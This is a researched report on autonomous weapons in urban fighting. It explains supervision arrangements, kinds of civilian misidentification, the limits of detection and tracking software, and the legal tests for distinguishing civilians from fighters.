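# Autonomous weapons in urban fighting: how civilians are misidentified and whether human review can stop it

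## The weapons, the human supervisor and the kinds of error

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for use against missiles, radars and ships. In urban fighting, however, most of the people a sensor detects in a street are civilians, and some of them will look, move or carry things much as fighters do. Misidentification means mistaking a protected person or object, such as a civilian, a medic or a hospital, for a lawful target. The usual safeguard is a person who reviews what the machine has found. How much that review can achieve depends heavily on the stage at which it happens and the kind of error.

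### What makes a weapon autonomous

The two main definitions of an autonomous weapon are nearly the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, applies the term to weapon systems that after activation "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" (ICRC, 2026). Engaging a target means applying force to it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the fullest account of how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or radio signals. The weapon fires when the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the outline and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know beforehand whom or what the weapon will hit, or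 exactly when and where.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once active, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition still applies when an operator watches the weapon and can override it. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security.

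Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies because its pressure plate serves as the sensor and a certain weight serves as the target profile. So do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and find it too broad for most purposes. Read literally, they argue, it would even cover a propaganda chatbot that picks people online and sends them messages. They also object to stricter definitions. The British Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, and so few systems qualified that Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up much. Lundgren and Wood also report that a UN expert group settled in 2026 on wording for lethal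 systems close to the Pentagon's.

The broad definition is more useful for studying misidentification because a weapon can fire at a civilian whom no person has looked at individually, whether its sensor is crude or sophisticated.

### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe the person's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the target. Ukraine's defence ministry described such a system in June 2026, when it presented new interceptor drones for use against Shahed-type attack drones. Outlook India reports that the operator selects a target and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target.

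With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervising person stops it in time. The close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. It fires even if the operator freezes, looks away or fails to understand the screen. The ICRC cites such guns, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles, as defences whose user can cancel or suspend an attack.

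When a human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after launch. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

The Pentagon calls a weapon with a supervisor on the loop an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". A weapon with a person in the loop roughly matches its "semi-autonomous" class, which covers weapons meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The loop terms have no agreed legal standing, according to Outlook India. The match with the Pentagon's classes is rough largely because it is hard to say what counts as a "group". Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. In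 an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against one such formation and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered. The directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. The problem is worse in a city, where five armed men whom an operator selected on a street corner can be deep inside a market ten minutes later, among people dressed exactly as they are.

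One also cannot tell from a weapon's hardware how it is supervised. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides on each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the Patriot to show that settings, rules of engagement and command determine which class a system falls into on a given day. Similarly, the American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final call on each target, according to Just Security.

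So an order or a software setting can move a weapon from one arrangement to another without new engineering. In April 2026 the US military approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes an expected shift of this kind, from people initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

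### Software that proposes targets, and drones that follow them

Public debate often lumps autonomous weapons together with two other technologies. One is the targeting decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve but does not itself fire. It may filter intelligence, forecast where troops will move or nominate a person for attack. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" is a reported example. It uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already marked as a target reaches a given place, and people decide what to do next.

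Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by who carries out the targeting decision. An autonomous weapon executes the decision itself, based on general choices people made beforehand about types of target, while a decision-support system helps a person make the decision. An autonomous weapon that mislabels a civilian as a fighter will therefore attack him unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the label and acts on it.

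That extra step is the main reason to think decision support is the safer of the two, but its value depends on how carefully the person checks. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. In the worst case, the user passively approves what the software recommends. Decision-support software can also introduce mistakes earlier. An autonomous weapon operates only during the mission itself, when forces find and attack the target, whereas decision-support software can be used well before that, when staff draw up target lists. It influences which people a commander considers, and a mistake made at that stage may be weeks old by the time anyone fires.

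The remedies differ too. For autonomous weapons, they are advance limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to call off the attack. The remedy for decision-support software depends on whether users can question and reject its proposals.

The other technology is the remotely piloted drone with automatic tracking. A pilot flies it, chooses a target on the screen and locks on, and the software steers the drone for the final seconds. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target in this way even after losing the data link. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has defined, and the US Department of Defense classes such terminal guidance as semi-autonomous. Both are right that a person chooses the target, but if the link is down, the pilot cannot stop the attack when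 the targeted man turns out to be carrying a child.

Some weapons are hard to classify as either autonomous or human-controlled. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups by hand. According to Just Security, each drone could also continue its mission without a radio signal, and identify and prioritise targets with its own computer vision. An observer on the ground could not have told which part of the target selection a person had made.

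People also misidentify targets without advice from a machine. Those mistakes belong in a separate class because they are the baseline for judging any claim about the machines, favorable or unfavorable.

### Four kinds of error

At least four different things can have happened in a bad strike, though reports tend to call them all "a mistake" or "a tragic error". The invented street scenes below show how much they differ.

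One kind of error is misidentifying an object. For example, a plumber crosses a junction with a long pipe wrench on his shoulder, and a drone's software labels the wrench a rifle and the plumber a fighter. A sharper image or a second camera angle might have prevented this error of perception.

*The wrong status.* A shopkeeper stands in his doorway with a rifle because looters came the night before. The camera and software correctly identify a man with a rifle, but an analyst or a program wrongly concludes that he belongs to the armed group that holds the next block. A sharper image would not prevent this error, because whether a person is a lawful target depends on his status or actions, and his appearance is at best a clue to these.

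A weapon can hit civilians because it was given *the wrong data*. Suppose a file lists the ground floor of a corner house as an armed group's radio post, but the group left in March and a dentist has rented the rooms since. The missile accurately hits the address in the file.

*Harm to a bystander.* A sniper fires from a third-floor window and the operator identifies him correctly. The warhead kills him and two children behind the wall of the next flat. The strike may or may not have been lawful, but it involved no misidentification, so even flawless recognition software would not have saved the children.

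Later sections sort their cases by these four kinds. Wrong status and wrong data can look alike, since an old file may lead somebody to take a man for a fighter. This report counts an error as wrong data if the record was out of date or belonged to another person, and as wrong status if somebody drew a false conclusion from correct, current facts.

Official categories do not always make these distinctions. The US Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as force against persons or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The plumber and the two children could therefore be counted together. The shopkeeper does not fit the definition well, because the commander did intend to hit him but was wrong about who he was. Even a complete count of unintended engagements would not show how often misidentification occurs.

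Some of these errors are also harder than others for a human supervisor to catch. A supervisor with a live picture and enough time has a fair chance of seeing that the supposed rifle is a wrench. To find out about the shopkeeper, the supervisor would have to watch for hours or ask someone who knows the street. The picture may give no hint about the dentist, and it doesn't show the children behind the wall.

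### What a city changes

Armed forces have so far kept most autonomous weapons away from conditions like these. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use them only against things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC describes mines as an exception, since armies have used them far more freely and with terrible results. It also sees the range of targets and situations widening, and gives loitering munitions for attack as one example.

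A city removes most of these protections. No barrier can keep civilians out of an area where they live. Walls, parked vans and awnings shorten sight lines, so a camera at street level sees only a small part of the scene, and a camera overhead sees mostly roofs and the tops of heads. A person may be visible for only a few seconds between doorways, which makes errors like the one in the plumber's case more likely and gives a supervisor little to look at.

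People also constantly move in and out of cover. When one man enters a stairwell and another comes out, the tracking software may treat them as the same person. If an operator had approved a strike on the first man, that approval then passes to the second, and the operator may never notice. Even when the tracking is correct, civilians can walk into the area or a fighter can lay down his weapon between approval and impact.

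A target profile for a tank can work because few civilian vehicles have a tank's shape, but a fighter in jeans and a T-shirt has no comparable outline. The system can go only by his behaviour and any weapon he carries openly, and some civilians in a town at war also carry weapons and behave in similar ways. The software may also be operating in an environment it was not designed for. Blanchard and Bruun note that AI systems tend to fail in such environments, and engineers call this gap between training data and conditions of use "distribution shift".

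Finally, civilians are close by, often in the next room. A system could therefore mislabel more people, and even an attack on a correctly identified target can kill civilians.

### Three ways to measure mistakes

Researchers commonly use three measures to test how well a system or a person tells fighters from civilians. The detection rate is the share of fighters who are labelled as fighters. The false alarm rate is the share of civilians who are labelled as fighters. Precision is the share of people labelled as fighters who really are fighters.

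There is a trade-off between the first two. If an engineer makes a given system apply the "fighter" label more readily, it will catch more fighters but also flag more civilians. The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. The false alarm rate is the share of all civilians in the street whom the system flags as fighters, while precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters. Where civilians greatly outnumber fighters, a manufacturer can truthfully report a low false alarm rate even if most of the people its system flags are civilians.

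All three depend on the tester knowing who the fighters in the trial were. If the tester takes the answers from the same outdated file that the system uses, an error in the file will count as a success. None of the three counts harm to the children in the next flat, because the label on the sniper was correct.

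## How onboard software detects and labels people in a street

A weapon that selects its own targets has to find people in a camera image before it can label any of them as fighters. Armed forces publish few details of how their systems do this, but civilian drones and research prototypes share a general method, and weapons probably use a similar one. The software works in steps, from image to aim point, and a mistake at one step usually carries over into the next.

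### From image to aim point

The camera sends the software a stream of still frames, often about thirty a second. A colour camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. In a thermal image, a warm body stands out against a cooler wall even in complete darkness. Both types of camera produce frames that the software receives as grids of numbers, with one or more per pixel.

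A neural network called an object detector then processes the grid. Engineers have trained it on thousands of images in which people drew boxes around objects and named them. For each object it detects, it returns a box, a class label such as "person" or "vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Small computers usually run a detector from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which is fast because it produces boxes and labels in a single pass.

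The label "person" does not show whether someone is a fighter. A designer might train the network on a class such as "armed person", or add a second network that searches the box around each person for a rifle. Either way, the label depends on the detail in the image.

The raw output has far too many boxes, often several on the same object. The software merges the duplicates and drops every box that scores below a threshold. With a higher threshold, it flags fewer civilians but misses more fighters.

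Many detectors analyse each video frame separately, so their results can be unsteady. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the programme, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that its first algorithms worked this way in Somalia. She said their markers flickered on and off over the same object, and the analysts soon stopped using them.

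Tracking software reduces this problem by predicting where each box should be in the next frame and linking it to the nearest good match. A track can then survive one missed frame, and a stray box that appears in only one frame is not tracked. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested detectors for small search-and-rescue drones. When they gave their own detector a short memory across frames, its false detections fell from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame.

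The software steers toward a single point, typically the centre of the tracked box. It converts the distance between that point and the centre of the image into an angle, then steers to bring the angle to zero. If one box covers two people standing close together, its centre may fall between them or on the wrong person.

### How many pixels a rifle fills

Suppose a drone hovers 100 metres above a street with its camera pointing straight down. If the lens covers an angle θ from one side of the picture to the other, the width of the ground in the picture is

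2 × height × tan(θ/2).

A 70-degree lens therefore covers 2 × 100 × tan 35°, or about 140 metres. A 4K camera spreads this over 3,840 pixels, so each pixel covers about 3.6 centimetres of ground. Seen from above, an adult is perhaps 50 centimetres across the shoulders and 30 centimetres from front to back, or about 14 by 8 pixels. A rifle 90 centimetres long and 5 centimetres thick, held flat, is about 25 pixels long and little more than one pixel thick. The table gives the same figures for other set-ups.

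| Camera and height | Ground per pixel | Person from above, in pixels | Rifle held flat, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K colour, 70° lens, 30 m | 1.1 cm | 46 × 27 | 82 × 4.6 |
| 4K colour, 70° lens, 100 m | 3.6 cm | 14 × 8 | 25 × 1.4 |
| The same 100 m frame, shrunk to 640 pixels wide | 21.9 cm | 2.3 × 1.4 | 4.1 × 0.2 |
| Thermal, 640 pixels wide, 45° lens, 100 m | 12.9 cm | 3.9 × 2.3 | 7.0 × 0.4 |

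The third row matters because many detectors accept only a fixed, fairly small image, so the software shrinks the camera frame to fit. Engineers can avoid this by cutting the frame into full-resolution tiles and processing them one by one. Venkat and Anjali needed 24 tiles for each 4K frame, which means 24 times the computation on a small board powered by the flight battery.

Hand-held objects are the hardest to identify because they cover so few pixels. A rifle one pixel thick appears as a short dark line, with no visible magazine, trigger guard or sight. The plumber's pipe wrench from the previous section would look much the same. If the man carries the object upright, the overhead camera records only its top end, a spot of two or three pixels. The software may still return "rifle" with a high score, but it is then relying on the length of the line, the man's posture, or whatever else tended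 to appear with rifles in the training images.

A longer lens shows more detail. With a 10-degree lens, the same camera at the same height shows a rifle about 11 pixels thick, but it covers only about 17 metres of street, so something else must first direct the weapon to the right place. The image also becomes more detailed as the weapon approaches. At 10 metres, the original 70-degree lens shows the rifle about 14 pixels thick, but a drone diving at 20 metres per second is then half a second from impact.

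Weapon recognition is a research subject of its own. *ArmFormer* (2025), for example, is a lightweight network for outlining weapons in images and sorting them by type in real time. Good results on weapons that fill much of the picture would not carry over to a weapon that appears as a line one pixel thick.

The way the display marks a person can hide a weapon from someone checking the result. According to Manson's interview with Hendrix, the Maven team had to choose between marking a person with an open box or a solid blob, and the blob could cover whatever he had on his shoulder.

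### Small, hidden and badly lit people

The most relevant recent test on military images is *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), by Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues at European research institutes and defence firms. They ran six versions of YOLO and two detectors of a newer type, DETR, on 3,316 video frames recorded at a French military site and a Norwegian testing facility. The recordings were new and not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on them.

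The group measured average precision (AP). Precision is the share of boxes that contain the right kind of object. To calculate AP, the tester ranks all boxes by score, works down the list, and averages the precision reached at each share of real objects found. A perfect detector would reach 100%. On aerial pictures, the best detector reached 27.1%, with a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half. On small objects in aerial pictures, which fill less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square, no detector exceeded 10% on a stricter version of AP that averages over tighter overlaps. At 100 metres, a person in the worked example fills about a ninth of that area. The detectors did much better on people who filled more than 96 by 96 pixels, and every detector that the group used without further training reached at least 58% on them by the stricter measure.

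The low figures partly reflect how detections are scored. The score is based on overlap, which is the area shared by the true box and the detector's box divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 14 by 8 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size two pixels too far across and two too far down, the overlap is 72/152, or 47%, and the detection counts as a miss even though the detector found the person. The same shift on a box of 100 by 60 pixels leaves an overlap of 90%. Liezenga and colleagues similarly note that boxes around tanks scored lower when they left out the gun barrel, a difference that may not matter in use.

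Venkat and Anjali used a more forgiving rule, which counts a detection if its centre falls inside the true box or just outside it. They trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on thermal images taken from high altitude and tested it on blocks of recordings it had not trained on. It found 54.5% of the people and drew an average of 0.14 boxes per frame with no person in them. At thirty frames a second, that would be about four false boxes every second, though many would be repeats on the same warm object. This count is not the false alarm rate, which can't be calculated from a test whose only class is "person".

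Movement and clothing greatly affected detection in the study's own 4K footage. At 117 metres, a walking person was among the detector's 16 best candidates in up to 92% of frames. A motionless person in earth-coloured clothing, filmed from between 30 and 117 metres, was among them in only 0 to 7.5% of frames. The result comes from a handful of clips at one site, but it suggests that a person can easily avoid detection by a colour camera by keeping still.

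Part of the shortfall comes from the drone's small onboard computer. When the drone sent its 16 best image crops to a larger model on the ground, the share of people found in mountain search images rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, but false detections did not clearly drop. This setup needs a working radio link, and one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomous drones is that they fear jamming will cut that link.

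Occlusion, where something blocks part of the view, further reduces the few pixels that show a person. If an awning hides everything but a person's legs, a detector trained on whole bodies may miss the person, or may put the legs and a neighbour's torso in one box. Software can sometimes find hidden people. Venkat and Anjali describe a drone system that combined thermal images taken along a flight path so that the foliage in front blurred away. It found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest, with one false alert. However, the drone had to fly slowly, at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and the people had to stay still, and neither condition holds in a busy street.

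Smoke and darkness are mainly a problem for colour cameras. A thermal camera works at night and through some kinds of smoke, but as the table shows, it usually captures each person with far fewer pixels. Ordinary window glass also blocks the infrared wavelengths that most thermal cameras record, so a family behind a closed window does not appear in their images.

A thermal image is also ambiguous because it shows only differences in temperature. On a hot afternoon a sunlit wall can be as warm as skin, and a person in front of it fades. An unfired rifle is about as warm as its surroundings and shows up, if at all, as a dark stripe across a bright body. Warm objects can also pass for people. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a hypothetical sensor that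 mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people. Such an error might never turn up in testing, and soldiers would have no reason to suspect it until after the shooting. The article also mentions an October 2020 video in which a sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

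### Unfamiliar places

Most of the failures above get worse when the conditions of use differ from the training data, a problem called distribution shift. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an example, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy in that test at about 25%.

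The program's task did not involve people, and the field changes a lot in five years. But later accounts of Maven describe the same pattern in actual use. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of yellow dust. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not distinguish intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30%.

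The algorithms recovered after the US military collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had its contractors retrain them. Retraining can therefore often fix distribution shift, but it takes time and large numbers of correctly labelled pictures, about 10,000 for a single algorithm according to *Point, click, destroy*. The labels can be poor. Maven's early volunteers from the armed services were inconsistent, Manson told The Wire China, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. A force entering a city for the first time has to rely on the training data it already has, while the city keeps changing as walls fall, dust settles and people put on winter coats.

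Laboratory tests can overstate how well a detector finds people. Drone frames taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so dividing them at random puts near-copies in both the training set and the test set. Venkat and Anjali compared this method with keeping whole blocks of recordings out of training. On the thermal dataset, their own detector found 32.7% of people with the published split and 12.3% with whole blocks kept out. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen some settings on frames that later served as test data. They also used a version of a well-known set of mountain search images in which 66 of the 103 published test pictures were exact copies of training pictures.

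The detection threshold also becomes less reliable at new locations. YOLO11n's threshold was set to allow 0.5 false detections per frame at one mountain location and then used unchanged at others, where the model produced 0.87 per frame in one run and 1.70 in another. An operator who had accepted the 0.5 rate after a trial would not have known that the rate at a new location was up to 3.4 times as high.

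Civilian training data helps only in part. Liezenga and colleagues gave one DETR detector extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs. Its average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on the military air images but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on images taken from the ground. They conclude that training on military images remains crucial. Venkat and Anjali also cite a test on video from a real search for a missing person. A detector that had found 84% of the people in the mountain search images produced no useful lead. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

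### Why a confidence score is not a probability

Simpson worried more about the Air Force program's overconfidence than its low accuracy. It was about 90% confident in its answers but got only about a quarter of them right. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The confidence score for a label looks like a probability because a formula converts the network's raw output to a value between 0 and 1. The last layer calculates this raw output, z, for each class, and it can be any number. A common formula is 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns a z of 2.2 into 0.90. During training, the software adjusts the network so that z is high for correct labels and low for wrong ones on the training images. This does not ensure that a label scored 0.90 has a 90% chance of being right in a street where the light and clothes differ from those in the training images.

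A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the label is correct. For example, nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 should be labeled correctly.

Suppose testers check 400 boxes that a detector has labelled "rifle". The detector gave 100 of them a score of 0.9, and 60 of those contain a rifle. It gave the other 300 a score of 0.6, and 150 of those contain one. A calibrated detector would have been right 90 times in the first group and 180 times in the second, so the scores are too high by 30 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. The average gap, weighted by the number of boxes, is (100 × 30 + 300 × 10)/400, or 15 points. Engineers call this the expected calibration error. Simpson's rough figures imply a gap of about 65 points.

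An engineer can correct the scores simply by dividing every z by the same number, chosen so that the scores fit a sample of checked images. Dividing by 2 turns a z of 2.2 into 1.1 and lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.75. The sample has to come from the place where the weapon will operate, because distribution shift can spoil the fit again. It also has to contain about the same proportion of armed people, which is especially important in a crowd that is almost entirely civilian. The correction never changes the order of the boxes, so if the plumber's wrench scored higher than a real rifle before, it still will afterwards.

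The score also applies only to the label. The armed shopkeeper from the previous section would be a civilian even if the software correctly labeled his rifle with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99.

### Camouflage and decoys

An opponent who knows that software is searching for him will try to hide from it or mislead it. In a 2026 Military Times article, Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He gave no test data, but his company builds such drones and has no commercial reason to understate their performance. It leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

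Experiments also show that people can fool image recognition with very simple tricks. Popular Science describes researchers who stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the software classified the apple as an iPod. Others put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85 mph. Neither result shows how often decoys would work on a battlefield, where the weapon's makers may have trained the software against known tricks.

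Deception can endanger civilians as well as protect fighters. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns that an adversary could craft inputs that lead a system to classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective. She adds that if fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, a system might come to treat all of them as legitimate targets. She does not report measured cases of either failure. Camouflage can also endanger civilians, because fighters who know about the drone keep still and cover themselves, while many residents still have to walk to fetch water. If Venkat and Anjali's footage is representative, the software will detect the residents far more often, and any false "fighter" labels will fall mostly on them.

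### Tracks that jump from one person to another

Tracking one person in the open is fairly easy. Somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 5 centimetres between frames. This is little more than one pixel for the 4K camera described above at a height of 100 metres, so the new box overlaps the old one almost completely.

Then the man walks under an awning and disappears from view for two seconds. He could be anywhere within 2.8 metres of where he vanished, an area of about 25 square metres. In a market with one person for every four square metres, about six people fit the prediction. The tracker has to pick one by colour and shape, and each person is a patch of 14 by 8 pixels. If it picks wrongly, the approval to strike the first man carries over to someone else, as in the earlier stairwell example. The tracker can also confuse two people when they pass close to each other and their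 boxes merge for a few frames.

Researchers call recognising somebody after such a gap re-identification. In *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 150 papers on detecting, identifying and re-identifying people from the air, and they treat each task as having its own difficulties at altitude. Adding cameras or flying lower makes a jump less likely. The designer can also set the software to drop the track after a long gap and require a new identification. That setting would be safer in a city, but the software would lose many real targets.

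Obstructions on the lens can also disrupt tracking. Manson told Hendrix that on small robotic boats, ocean spray could interrupt an algorithm's tracking of a ship, which is far larger and slower than a person in a market.

### What the published figures cover

Bloomberg published the best-known military comparison of detection software and human analysts in 2024, using Pentagon data. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that the software, Maven, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, and that Maven's figure dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Nordot describes the same figures more narrowly, saying that the task was to identify a tank and that the drop occurred in snow. If so, the figures don't directly measure how well Maven identifies people in a street. "60% accuracy" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the software found 60% of the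 tanks or that 60% of its tank labels were right.

The 84% figure for humans is also uncertain and may come from one trial. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team found it hard to decide whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

Newer information comes from Manson's book, mostly through interviews and reviews, and no source gives a full test report. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after operators in Somalia had begun to find it useful. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the system still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after it reached Ukraine. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that automatic target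 recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US has been developing for a war in the Pacific. Late deliveries and bureaucratic infighting contributed to this, as well as poor recognition.

Software has also detected people whom analysts missed or were slow to notice. Manson told Hendrix that in Somalia an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. *Point, click, destroy* describes another occasion, when an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of an imminent drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. These are single episodes that people involved in the programme chose to recount, but they are believable, because software does not get bored and can process the whole frame at once. In both cases the software only had to detect a person, not determine whether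 that person was a fighter.

Neither Venkat and Anjali nor Liezenga and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell an armed person from an unarmed one. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, cars and vans into one "vehicle" class so that they could use detectors trained on civilian pictures, and they note that a human operator would still have to judge the threat. They did not test the largest versions of the DETR detectors or vision-language models, a newer kind of AI that handles images and text together. Since bigger models did better in their test, today's best models may well outperform the ones they tested, at least on hardware too heavy for a small drone.

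Outsiders can check almost nothing about weapons in service. Viveros Álvarez notes that armed forces often refuse, on national security grounds, to disclose details of their systems, including the training data. According to Kraus, Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years, and its budget is classified.

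## What makes a person a lawful target, and how much of it a sensor can see

A camera can show that a man is holding a rifle. Whether an opponent may lawfully shoot him depends on whose side he is on, what he is doing at that moment and whether he can still fight, and some of these facts do not appear in any image. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

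### The legal test

The principle of distinction, set out in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains, and civilians are roughly everyone else. An attacker may target combatants even when they are not fighting, but must not target civilians.

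Under Article 51, civilians keep this protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define direct participation, but the words "for such time" mean that the loss of protection is temporary. A baker who fires at a patrol is a lawful target while he is firing, but not once he is back at work. Nathan Wood notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) that this time limit does not apply to members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat role. Their opponents may target them anywhere and at any time.

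If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat him as one. It does not specify how much doubt is enough. When a weapon selects its own targets, somebody has to turn this rule into a setting beforehand. The obvious choice is the detector's confidence score, but that score applies only to the label the detector assigns, not to whether the person is legally a civilian.

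Article 41 protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A fighter qualifies if the enemy has captured him, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if he cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The article also covers people whom the attacker should, in the circumstances, have recognised as out of the fight, so an attacker who fails to notice a white flag may still have violated it.

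The precautions in Article 57 require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, they must cancel or suspend the attack. No one can do this once a drone has lost its radio link, so much more depends on what the user knew at launch.

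By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. The treaty itself does not bind these six states, but customary law does. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as a legal duty. The ICRC's study of customary law lists distinction as Rule 1, and the ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1* places state practice on doubtful cases under Rule 6.

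Protocol I was written for wars between states, but much urban fighting involves armed groups. Protocol II, which covers civil wars, has the same rule on direct participation. Wood argues that the presumption of civilian status also applies in civil wars, because nothing in Protocol II contradicts it.

### Six people in one street

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group whose members wear ordinary clothes, and a drone that can select its own targets flies over a street with six people in it.

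| Person | The legal question | What an image shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifleman firing at a patrol | Is he a member of the group, or taking a direct part in the fighting? | A man, a rifle and a muzzle flash | Very little while he is firing |
| Plumber carrying a pipe | The same | A man with a dark line on his shoulder | Enough detail to tell a pipe from a rifle |
| Shopkeeper standing in his doorway with a rifle | The same | A man and a real rifle | Whose side he is on and why he is armed |
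| Unarmed lookout at a window, on the phone | Is he helping the group to carry out an attack? | A man holding a phone | What he is saying, and to whom |
| Wounded fighter lying beside his rifle | Can he still defend himself? | A still body and a rifle | Whether he is conscious and able to shoot |
| Fighter raising his hands | Is he clearly expressing an intention to surrender? | Raised arms, if the camera angle allows | What he calls out, and whether he has given up his weapon |

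A rifleman is easy to identify as a lawful target only while he is firing. Once he lowers the rifle and walks home, he is still a target if he has a continuous combat role in an armed group, but not if he is a civilian who joined in for an hour, and the image would be the same in both cases.

Article 65 of the Protocol allows civilian civil defence workers, such as firefighters and rescue crews, to carry light weapons to keep order or defend themselves without losing their protection. Where there is fighting on land, the parties are supposed to limit these weapons to handguns, to help others tell the workers apart from combatants. A soldier at a checkpoint can recognise a handgun, but in the overhead 4K image from the previous section, taken from 100 metres, a 20-centimetre pistol is less than six pixels long.

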